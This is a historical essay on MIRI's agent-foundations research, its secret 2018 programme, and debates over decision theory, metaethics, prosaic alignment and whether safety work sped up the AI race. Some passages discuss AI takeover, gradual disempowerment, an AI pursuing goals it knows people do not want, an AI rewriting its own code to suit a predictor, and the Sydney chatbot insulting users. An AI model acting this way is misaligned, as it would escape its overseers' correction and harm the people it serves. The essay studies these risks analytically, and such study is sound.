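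LessWrong comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) were mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace called the policy very bad for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for an organisation concerned only with research progress. Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone gave him the confidence to go beyond what everyone else took for granted.

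Other commenters worried more about how secrecy would affect people outside MIRI. Donald Hobson argued that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. He said they needed material to read for years before they could join, and that even rough notes would help. A user called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI does, expected to be frustrated if the work repeated something MIRI already knew. John Maxwell described a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software independently, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. He suggested that several AI safety teams could catch one another's errors and combine their best ideas if they could see one another's work.

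Two commenters tried to criticise the research itself. Maxwell thought that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" to mean both finding the best value of a mathematical function and changing the world to suit an agent's preferences. Charlie Steiner doubted that replacing neural networks would make AI much easier to understand, since a program that recognises cats has to be complicated however it is built. If Steiner was right, the programme was unlikely to fulfil one of its central hopes. MIRI may have had a good answer, but nobody outside MIRI could judge it.

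At first the programme seemed to be going well, and in 2018 nobody leading it expected it to end soon. MIRI aimed to hire about ten researchers in two years. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three hires so far, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. By the end of 2019 MIRI had hired eight and expected a ninth. It still described its progress as steady, but the concrete results were disappointing.

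A year later MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme as their main work. They had concluded that the programme was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. Some staff left, others tried to salvage the ideas, and the rest turned to different experiments. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory.

Sabien later defended a similar decision in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). He called a "research push of 2020/2021" absolutely the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. His dates do not quite match those of the programme MIRI wound down in December 2020, so he may have meant a different effort.

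### What secrecy cost

MIRI partly avoided the problems it had predicted for itself. It came close to its hiring target, and in 2020 it raised about $6.4 million, although more than two-thirds of that came from Open Philanthropy. Donors in general had little information for judging its work, since MIRI also kept much of its other research private and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative.

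Secrecy probably did more harm to other researchers. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, complained that nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or why it had failed. MIRI had explained its strategic mistakes, but the critic knew of no detailed technical account of them. Other researchers might therefore repeat the same work, or simply trust MIRI's pessimism about their approaches. This was a serious loss in a small field, where a good description of a failed approach can save someone years of work.

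Secrecy also strained trust. After the 2010 deletion, a past donor asked what the institute would be willing to lie to its supporters about. Someone at the institute replied that they would not lie about what donations were likely to achieve or evidence of the institute's failures. Years later, people criticised MIRI for keeping some projects secret even from coworkers. One commenter thought this was no stranger than working for a military contractor. Another answered that if the methods of mainstream organisations were good enough, nobody would need MIRI. A third had heard that some people found the confidentiality rules "fairly paralyzing", although the policy was meant to let researchers think freely.

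It is harder to say what the policy prevented. Today's leading AI companies advanced by scaling up systems trained by gradient descent, the method MIRI was trying to replace. A failed alternative would probably not have helped them much, though one of its parts might have been useful. MIRI had recognised that its results mattered less to capabilities if deep learning was already close to AGI. The policy therefore probably prevented little harm, but nobody could be sure of that in 2018, so it may still have been a reasonable precaution.

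Soares did not consider secrecy as an explanation for the programme's failure, but it could have contributed to two that he did consider, poor execution and a flawed theory. Outside engineers might have noticed mistakes, and somebody like Steiner might have found a flaw in the theory early. If the subject was too hard, publishing everything would have shown more people how hard it was but otherwise made little difference.

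All of these explanations fit what outsiders saw, which was a confident announcement, two years with few details and an admission of failure. MIRI's public mathematics, a rough comparison, was open to criticism throughout and did not solve alignment either, which slightly favours the view that the problem was hard. But it left theorems that other people could check and use. To learn why the closed programme failed, outsiders would need its notes and code, or an open attempt at the same ideas.

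MIRI could also have shown its work to a few trusted outsiders who agreed to keep it private. That would have exposed the programme to some criticism with much less risk of a leak. The 2018 update mentions sharing results with other closed safety groups, but only as something MIRI might do later.

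## The focus on decision theory and on a single risk

Most of the mathematics MIRI published belongs to agent foundations and has little to do with neural networks. MIRI chose the subject because it thought people who built a superintelligence without understanding reasoning and choice in general would make fatal mistakes. It worried most that they would give the machine a goal that would lead it to take over the world. Critics doubted that the mathematics would apply to real AI, and some thought MIRI was neglecting other risks.

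### Newcomb's problem

The institute's interest in decision theory is easiest to understand from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed the player's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

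Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the opaque box is very good evidence that the million is there, so the average winnings are:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the player's choice can't change what is in them. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. With these sums, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, so the two theories give different answers even when the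 predictor is poor.

People rarely meet such a predictor, but a computer program easily could, since anyone with a copy of its code can run the copy and see what it chooses. Suppose an AI that follows the causal theory learns on Monday that a predictor will inspect its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. It can still affect the prediction by changing its code, so by its own theory it should rewrite itself as a program that takes one box, which raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. If the predictor had inspected the code on Sunday, the AI should keep taking both boxes under the same theory. An AI built on the causal theory would not keep to it, and what it became would depend on when other agents examined it. Anything its builders had proved about the original program might not be true of the new one.

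The evidential theory also has problems, because it can advise people against a harmless act just because the act would be evidence of something bad. Yudkowsky, Dai and others looked for a theory in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its program does everywhere the program runs, including in the predictor's simulation. Such an agent takes one box. But to compare its options, it has to consider what would happen if its program gave an answer that it does not in fact give. Because the program's answer follows logically from its code, the agent has to reason about something logically impossible, such as seven being even.

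### Why MIRI started with reliable agents

Difficulties of this kind led from decision theory into the rest of agent foundations. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, summarised the main topics:

- Decision theory: how an agent should choose when others can copy or predict it, and how it can avoid becoming an easy target for threats.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too expensive to check, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is a seven.
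- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason reliably about a more powerful agent, such as its own successor, without simulating it.
- Epistemology: how an agent should learn about a physical world that contains the agent itself.

MIRI called this work "highly reliable agent design", meaning the search for an architecture that would reliably pursue some set of objectives, even in situations its programmers had never imagined. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* starts there because, of the challenges it describes, this one offered the most questions that people could already work on. Researchers often choose problems this way, but reliability doesn't make an AI with the wrong objectives any safer, so somebody would still have to choose the objectives.

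Dewey had long asked people at MIRI why they thought the work was so important, and often got no clear answer. The strongest argument he could reconstruct was that people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is powerful enough, that designers who don't know how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. Soares, who then ran MIRI, called this a decent summary but disliked the last part. He did not expect AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe, and thought that a seriously flawed design would most probably just fail to work.

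Soares was concerned about early decisions that look small but are very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares expected any realistic AI to reason under logical uncertainty, and thought its developers would need to understand how it did so to keep its thinking directed at the right problems. MIRI studied the subject for this reason, not because it foresaw a particular disaster that the theory would prevent.

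A theory like this could be useful even if no one built an AI from it. Researchers who were less confused about reasoning might be better at predicting and repairing faults in other people's systems. The more ambitious hope was for a theory exact enough for a team to design an agent they fully understood. MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI needed something close to this exact theory, which was much harder to get.

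### Was metaethics solved?

Before people can decide which values to give an AI, they need some idea of what would make that choice correct. This question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether there are moral facts. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky described metaethics as "a solved problem", though one reader wondered whether he was exaggerating.

In Yudkowsky's solution, the word "right" refers to a fixed and very complicated question about such things as whether everyone survives, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The question also covers the moral arguments that would change a person's mind. His essay *By Which It May Be Judged* compares morality to arithmetic. If someone ground up a table holding a heap of two apples and a heap of three, they would find no six in the dust, but two times three would still be six. Similarly, people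 can compare the world with a definite moral standard even though it is not written on a stone tablet anywhere in the universe.

Dai thought this left most of the problem unsolved. He caricatured it as someone who cannot say what X means proposing to simulate some very clever people, ask them for the value of X, and define X as whatever they answer. He expected a real solution to seem overwhelmingly obvious in retrospect, as the Bayesian view of probability had seemed to him. Readers of Yudkowsky's posts disagreed about whether he defined "right" as the result of coherent extrapolated volition or only expected that process to find what was right. If his careful readers disagreed about this, the theory was not yet clear enough to put into a machine.

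In *Morality Isn't Logical* (December 2012), Dai argued that moral reasoning lacks what makes mathematics trustworthy. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they need not worry that somebody will prove the opposite, but people constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. For all anyone knows, a person thinking about fairness might reach quite different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in another order or in another mood, and might only be wandering from one conclusion to another. If so, an AI that extrapolated people's wishes might get an answer that depended on arbitrary details of its method.

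One commenter compared the present state of ethics to mathematics under the Pythagoreans, who had no careful definition of number and disagreed about whether irrational numbers existed. Later mathematicians still managed to make the subject rigorous. Dai agreed that the same might happen in ethics, but said that nobody yet knew how to reason carefully about morality and that it might be impossible. Yudkowsky believed that an exact description of morality existed, but replied that he had not claimed to have one. He said his own moral arguments mostly appealed to reasons he hoped other people shared, "not derivations from axioms". This is a reasonable philosophical position, but much weaker than what the builders of a Friendly AI would have needed.

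In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai listed the possibilities that he could not rule out:

1. There are facts about what everyone should want, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences.
2. There are such facts, and they motivate part of most minds, but other drives compete with them.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should want, but there is a correct way to turn confused drives and feelings into consistent preferences.
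4. There is no correct way to do this, but each person who reflected for long enough would settle on one set of values.
5. Reflection does not settle down, and a person could end up with different values because of something as trivial as a cup of coffee.
6. There are no facts even about what is rational, so no decision theory is the right one.

Yudkowsky replied that his own view was the third or fourth of those Dai described. He thought people already knew enough to dismiss the idea that some fact could motivate every possible mind.

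Which possibility is true matters a great deal for the design of an AI. If the first were true, the institute's founders would have been roughly right in 2000 to expect greater intelligence to bring greater morality. If the fifth were true, coherent extrapolated volition would have no single answer to find. The sixth would also undermine the search for a correct decision theory. Dai needed to show only that nobody had good enough grounds to stake the future on one of these answers, not that Yudkowsky was wrong.

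### Philosophy by amateurs

The institute's supporters expected to settle such questions themselves. In 2013 Muehlhauser told Dai that philosophers who comment on a science from outside often do worse than scientists who work in it and can also think philosophically. One LessWrong contributor hoped the community would work hard enough to have answers before advanced AI arrived, and admitted having discovered the problem's urgency only about six months earlier. Another asked what would happen if Yudkowsky's theory was wrong, since "the galaxy is at stake".

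Criticism was also hard to get from professional philosophers. The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) discussed the exchange between Yudkowsky and Dai, but its writer found it hard to take LessWrong seriously and regarded the Singularity as "borderline pseudoscience".

In 2025 Dai listed some beliefs that AI safety researchers had inherited from Yudkowsky. One was that decision theory was the most important open philosophical problem for AI safety, because metaethics was solved and researchers could postpone the question of values. Another was that academic philosophers were bad at their jobs but the problems were not very hard, so able alignment researchers could solve them along the way. Dai regretted not having argued harder against these views. He thought he had perhaps held back because he benefited from them, since the community took his interest in decision theory seriously.

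Dai now sees the shortage of good philosophers as a sign that civilisation is not ready for advanced AI, and does not think it permits anyone to improvise. He compared AI companies, which employ almost no professional philosophers, to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he objected especially to solving philosophical problems to a deadline and putting the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers think those answers are wrong. Another participant asked whether someone with good reason to think academic philosophy was broken should still defer to it, but noted that other people's mistakes do not make one's own theory right.

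Kosoy gave the best defence of the old approach. She thought philosophers had lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now supplied. She also rejected Dai's division between metaethics and decision theory. She argued that values get their meaning from their role in a mind, and that decisions make sense only in light of those values, so she wanted a single theory of agents that covered both. She thought researchers could fail by not taking the puzzles seriously, but also by doubting endlessly, because every useful idea is undeveloped at first.

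A sceptical commenter replied that formal methods would strip out everything that made people care about the questions, and that ethics has no correct answers. Kosoy answered by distinguishing a theory of human preferences from a theory of what it means for anything to have preferences. She did not expect a theory of human preferences to be simple, just as no simple law gives the shape of Africa. But there may be fairly simple laws of how continents form, and she hoped for a similarly simple theory of what it means to have preferences. Dai had said something similar in 2012, that he expected the correct decision theory to be simple but thought human values might be complex.

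Kosoy's distinction makes agent foundations look like a sensible subject for mathematicians. It is a weaker defense of the 2013 plan, because an AI meant to carry out humanity's wishes would also have needed the complicated theory.

### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were on logical uncertainty, and one was on how a system can reason about computations like its own. The selection favoured newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because a larger grant would pay for people like them.

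Two of four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on a method called logical induction, was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare impressions.

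The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The output as a whole seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

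Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and partly to recognise that as early as 2001 MIRI had described in depth the problem of giving an AI the right values. This was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

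The review had some weaknesses. MIRI predicted beforehand that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers already leaned towards safety research done close to the most advanced AI work. But MIRI chose the papers itself, and some of the reviewers took the danger from AI very seriously, so it would be hard to blame the result on ignorance or hostility.

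Dewey published his own reasons for doubt in 2017. He thought a mature theory of reliable agents had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for the other research. He had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to design or repair a working AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but nobody seemed to have applied it. He thought that if such theories were going to help with advanced AI, some should already be helping with current systems.

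Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test, since it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose theories later engineers used to choose their tools. The comparison shows what success would look like, but MIRI had no result of that importance in 2017.

Dewey also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the research, although he gave a counterexample. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers supported it. He attributed this to social barriers and poor communication, and admitted that the same could explain why few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the rest of MIRI's research. He thought MIRI was about the right size. In his view, a one-in-ten chance that the work would be very useful justified continuing it,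 especially as few others would fund it, but he was ambivalent about expanding it.

Open Philanthropy (2017) soon gave MIRI a larger grant, of $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and it sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. The review convinced Open Philanthropy that MIRI had a real chance of producing something extremely valuable, but its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. Five years later, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described MIRI's approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

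### Prosaic alignment

Dewey preferred other research mainly because of a programme that Christiano had been developing since about the time OpenAI was founded. Christiano thought people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and he called this "prosaic AGI". According to *What just happened?*, he was arguing both with people who thought nobody could do useful work until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like, and with people who thought aligning a prosaic AGI was probably hopeless.

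Christiano expected AI developers to have much more room for error than MIRI did. He argued that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. If its idea of what they want is even roughly right, it will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and they can then correct the remaining errors. He compared perfect behaviour to a point inside a huge crater of good-enough behaviour, and thought developers only had to land somewhere in the crater. Dewey hoped developers could do this by training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of.

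This would not help if an AI understood what people wanted and pursued something else. It also left open how people could supervise an AI whose work they could no longer check. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which meant training an AI to imitate a person and then combining many copies into a more capable system that might still be safe. Yudkowsky objected that this hid the hard part of the problem in how the copies worked together. Ngo broadly agrees with him, and thinks the engineering that Christiano and others later did at OpenAI soon became disconnected from the theory.

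Some people were confident early on that neural networks would lead to general AI. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long private document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. In 2019 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, told its safety team that he expected AGI in about six years. Ngo recalls that almost nobody at DeepMind sympathised except Shane Legg, one of its founders. Another researcher remembers telling several people at MIRI in early 2017 that neural networks would obviously produce AGI by 2027, and thinking less of them when they did not find it obvious. The researcher had also assumed that alignment would be no harder than the problems the field regularly solved, and now cringes at that assumption.

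In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning methods. But from 2017 its main programme was the secret search for an alternative to those methods.

### Agent foundations after deep learning

The prediction behind prosaic alignment has held up well. The most capable AI systems are neural networks trained with enormous computing power, and nobody needed a theory of ideal agents to build them. Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected MIRI's work to be least useful under these conditions.

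Ngo accepts this but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. He argues that prosaic AGI was both a forecast and a research strategy, and that the success of the forecast does not vindicate the strategy. He thinks Christiano and MIRI both saw understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch, and overlooked that people might build an AGI without understanding intelligence and then use a better theory to align it. This possibility is now his reason for working on agent foundations.

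A commenter on Ngo's retrospective objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, and that studying human minds seemed more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. A subject that nobody understands looks messy whether or not a simple theory exists. He also mentioned expected utility theory, which changed many people's thinking about decisions, and said that leading researchers in agent foundations hope for something as powerful. Another participant pointed out that only a few people had ever seriously tried to find such a theory.

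The history of science gives Ngo a reason to keep looking for a simple theory, but it is a biased sample because people remember the fields where somebody found one. Ngo acknowledged that some fields have stayed messy.

One of the earliest contributors was less hopeful and did not think agent foundations had much to do with aligning the AI that companies are now developing. This commenter had supplied the main result behind a well-known paper on "Löbian cooperation", in which two programs that can read each other's code cooperate because each can prove that the other will. The problem it solves is much like Newcomb's. The commenter called agent foundations "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to say whether it deserved money or prestige.

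Others in the thread thought theory had done more than this. One suggested that the ideas of deceptive AI and of systems that develop unintended goals during training owe more to theoretical safety research than to machine learning. Another named several promising lines of theoretical work, including multi-agent game theory and using causal diagrams to define an agent, but admitted that none was ready for use in real systems. Ngo counted both of these lines of work as agent foundations, and pointed out that nobody had promoted any of the listed work as prosaic alignment.

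On this evidence, it was reasonable for a few people to study agent foundations, but unwise for MIRI to rely on it. Its best results have lasted as mathematics and as ways of describing the problem. But MIRI's plan required a nearly complete theory before anyone else built AGI, and the outside reviewers had good reasons in 2016 to doubt that one would be ready in time.

### Takeover and the other dangers

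Almost all of this research, including Christiano's, was about keeping an AI from pursuing goals that nobody intended. Dai and others had named several other dangers.

Misuse is the simplest of the other risks. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner is dangerous if the owner wants to harm people, and Hibbard had warned in 2003 about machines that served profit or military power. A small group that controlled such an AI might also gain power over everyone else without intending harm at first. Better alignment does nothing to prevent this and could make it worse, because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to someone seizing power.

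In 2013, Dai stressed to Muehlhauser the danger of conflict among many AIs. He gave roughly even odds to Yudkowsky's scenario, a fast takeoff by a single AI, and Hanson's, a slower takeoff spread across the world. In Hanson's scenario, competition would force each AI to grab resources before its rivals did, and the winners would be those that cared about little else. Hanson thought this would be acceptable, but Dai thought it would be terrible. This outcome could happen even if every AI faithfully served its owner, since an owner who held back would lose ground to the rest.

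Decision theory is of some use in bargaining between AIs, which makes MIRI's research a little broader than its critics suggest. Suppose two AIs must divide some resources. One proposes a split, and the other can accept it or destroy the resources. An AI that accepts any offer above zero invites its rival to demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky's proposal, as a commenter described it in 2025, is to refuse unfair offers just often enough that the rival gains nothing by making them. If the rival demands 80 per cent, the AI accepts with a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The rival then gets 50 per cent on average (0.625 × 80 per cent), the same as if it had asked for half. But this works only if the rival can see or predict the policy, and if it demands 80 per cent anyway, the resources are destroyed 37.5 per cent of the time.

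Dai worried most about philosophical error. People could misunderstand their own values and ask an AI for the wrong thing, and the AI could do it. He calls such dangers illegible safety problems because developers and decision-makers cannot easily see or understand them, and so have no reason to stop. He fears that AI will improve faster at technology than at philosophy or strategy, giving people the power to make permanent decisions before they know how to make them well.

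The usual reply is that preventing takeover has to come first. If an AI with the wrong goals takes control, nobody will be able to deal with misuse, war or bad philosophy. A first superintelligence that shares human values can help solve all of them. Dai partly agreed, since he also thought a fast takeoff by a single AI would probably end with the AI pursuing something worthless.

This reply made most sense for MIRI's original plan. A sovereign Friendly AI was supposed to look after everything, so its designers had little reason to prepare separately for misuse or conflict. The task AI that replaced it would only follow instructions, so its operators' character and judgement became part of the problem. The reply also depends on a fast takeoff. If AI improves over years and in many places, people have to deal with powerful companies, hostile governments and competing AIs long before any single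 system could take over.

Other researchers have since developed the case that people could lose control without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's needs. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, for instance, depends less on its citizens' consent. Each step could look sensible to the people who took it, and anyone who refused would lose out to rivals. This could happen without any AI deceiving anyone or seizing power, so a test for hidden bad intentions would not reveal the danger.

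## Whether the warnings helped start the race to build AI

Competition between AI companies makes most of these dangers worse, and Dai thinks MIRI helped start it. He wrote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI "predictably inspired" others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join a race. He also wrote that it left people who wanted a pause struggling for attention and money.

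People from the early community helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic start or grow. It is much harder to show that the companies would not have existed without them, or that MIRI's plan influenced the founders more than its warnings did.

### From the early community to the companies

The earliest reported link is a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, where Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI, according to an article that Dai cites in a footnote to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had made an introduction to Peter Thiel, who was already funding the institute. Dai looked for an explanation for the introduction but could not find one.

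In 2000 the institute still wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, so Yudkowsky's talk was probably not a warning. If it led Legg to pursue AGI, it did so by making AGI attractive. Legg later took the danger seriously, and Ngo's *What just happened?* describes him as an early LessWrong user who gave talks about it before DeepMind existed.

The introduction to Thiel may have mattered more, because few investors in 2010 would have considered funding a company that aimed to build AGI. But nobody knows whether DeepMind's founders would have found the money elsewhere.

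Worry about AI was part of the reason for OpenAI from the start, since Musk and Altman presented it in December 2015 as a protection against misuse. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he was writing seven years later about one of its harshest critics, and he did not explain whether Yudkowsky's warnings or his earlier enthusiasm had mattered.

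Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant came in 2017, more than a year after OpenAI was founded, so it did not create OpenAI. But it gave OpenAI money and the approval of a funder that took the danger seriously, which may have made it easier for worried researchers to work there.

Anthropic has the closest ties to the community. Amodei was lead author on the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and led much of OpenAI's work on larger models before he left to co-found Anthropic. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Dai declined to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans. Tallinn has since argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic without him. This is plausible for Anthropic in 2021, but a similar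 argument would be much less plausible for DeepMind in 2010.

### The plan and the warning

Byrnes thinks Dai has conflated MIRI's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with Yudkowsky's decision to give talks and introduce people to investors. Either could have happened without the other. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Byrnes doubted that MIRI's plan did much by itself to speed up the race. He would be surprised if Demis Hassabis had started DeepMind partly because he expected MIRI to succeed and wanted to beat it. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI not to build anything powerful, and pointed out that DeepMind's research went in a very different direction.

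Byrnes found it more plausible that publicity about the danger brought superintelligence closer, because people also learned from it how important AI might become. But the publicity also helped create the field of alignment, and he tends to think that people whose lives are at risk should hear about the danger. Dai is not well placed to object to the publicity, since he asked the institute for more of it in 2004.

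The distinction is useful, but it leaves out what the warnings recommended. For years Yudkowsky argued both that superhuman AI could destroy humanity and that a careful group should build it first. Anyone who accepted both claims but trusted their own judgement more than MIRI's had a reason to start a rival project. A campaign against anyone building superhuman AI might have inspired fewer companies to try.

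This is the best version of Dai's charge, but little direct evidence supports it. Musk and Altman wanted to spread AI as widely as possible, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's plan for a small closed team, and Dai quotes no founder who credits that plan.

### How safety research led to ChatGPT

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the later technical work that made it useful. He saw some of this work himself, having joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021.

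Around 2018, researchers were looking for ways to supervise an AI whose work people could not fully check. Christiano had proposed iterated amplification. Geoffrey Irving, also at OpenAI, suggested that two AIs could debate in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted AIs to help people evaluate harder tasks. All of them worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the AI to give answers that this second model scores highly.

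Researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments. OpenAI then applied it to language models in a series of papers that ended with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who only wanted to make AI more capable would have done very little of this work differently. He also thinks the more principled methods of supervision that were supposed to come next mostly never arrived.

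The wish to use human feedback also became a reason to build larger models. Irving told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that his team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model capable of a meaningful conversation about human values. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI.

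By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing.

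DeepMind took a similar path after Irving moved there. Its most senior researchers had expected progress to come from agents in virtual worlds, and they paid little attention to GPT-2. Irving convinced them that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis had thought the method was too easy to work, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

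Anthropic's first paper described a language assistant that was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing an assistant so that they could try to align it, rather than making an existing one safer, and that they called this tackling alignment directly.

Ngo's account is stronger on who did the work than on why they did it. Papers and published interviews support much of the sequence of events, but he relies on his own memory and private conversations for several of the motives. He originally wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power. He withdrew this accusation when commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

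### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align an AI would involve training it on people's judgements of its behaviour, so researchers needed to find out how well this worked. He did not think all RLHF research was good for safety.

He also argued that the side effects were small. Imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples written by people, worked nearly as well, and he thought RLHF added little to AI's commercial value at the time. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so he expected them to account for a small part of its progress. As for ChatGPT, he thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and done "this or something else equally good".

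Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought Schulman was a poor example of someone who would have done the work anyway, because Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, Habryka knew of no capabilities lab that had set up RLHF before ChatGPT. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving had led that project after leaving OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that outsiders would have done the same.

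The technical evidence is mixed:

- OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3 with supervised training and a later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, such as their training data.
- People whom OpenAI paid to rate answers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Ngo cites this against Christiano. But OpenAI had trained the small model on such ratings, and Ngo accepted that this could have greatly exaggerated the benefit.
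- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and alarmed its users in early 2023. Habryka and Ngo believe that Microsoft had not used RLHF and that this shows why ChatGPT needed it. Habryka's belief rested on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the system.

Habryka and Christiano were closer to agreement on the total effect of ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that it was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, or 2 to 5 per cent of the $200 billion to $500 billion he thought was invested in AI in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept that, and thought an increase of this size might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

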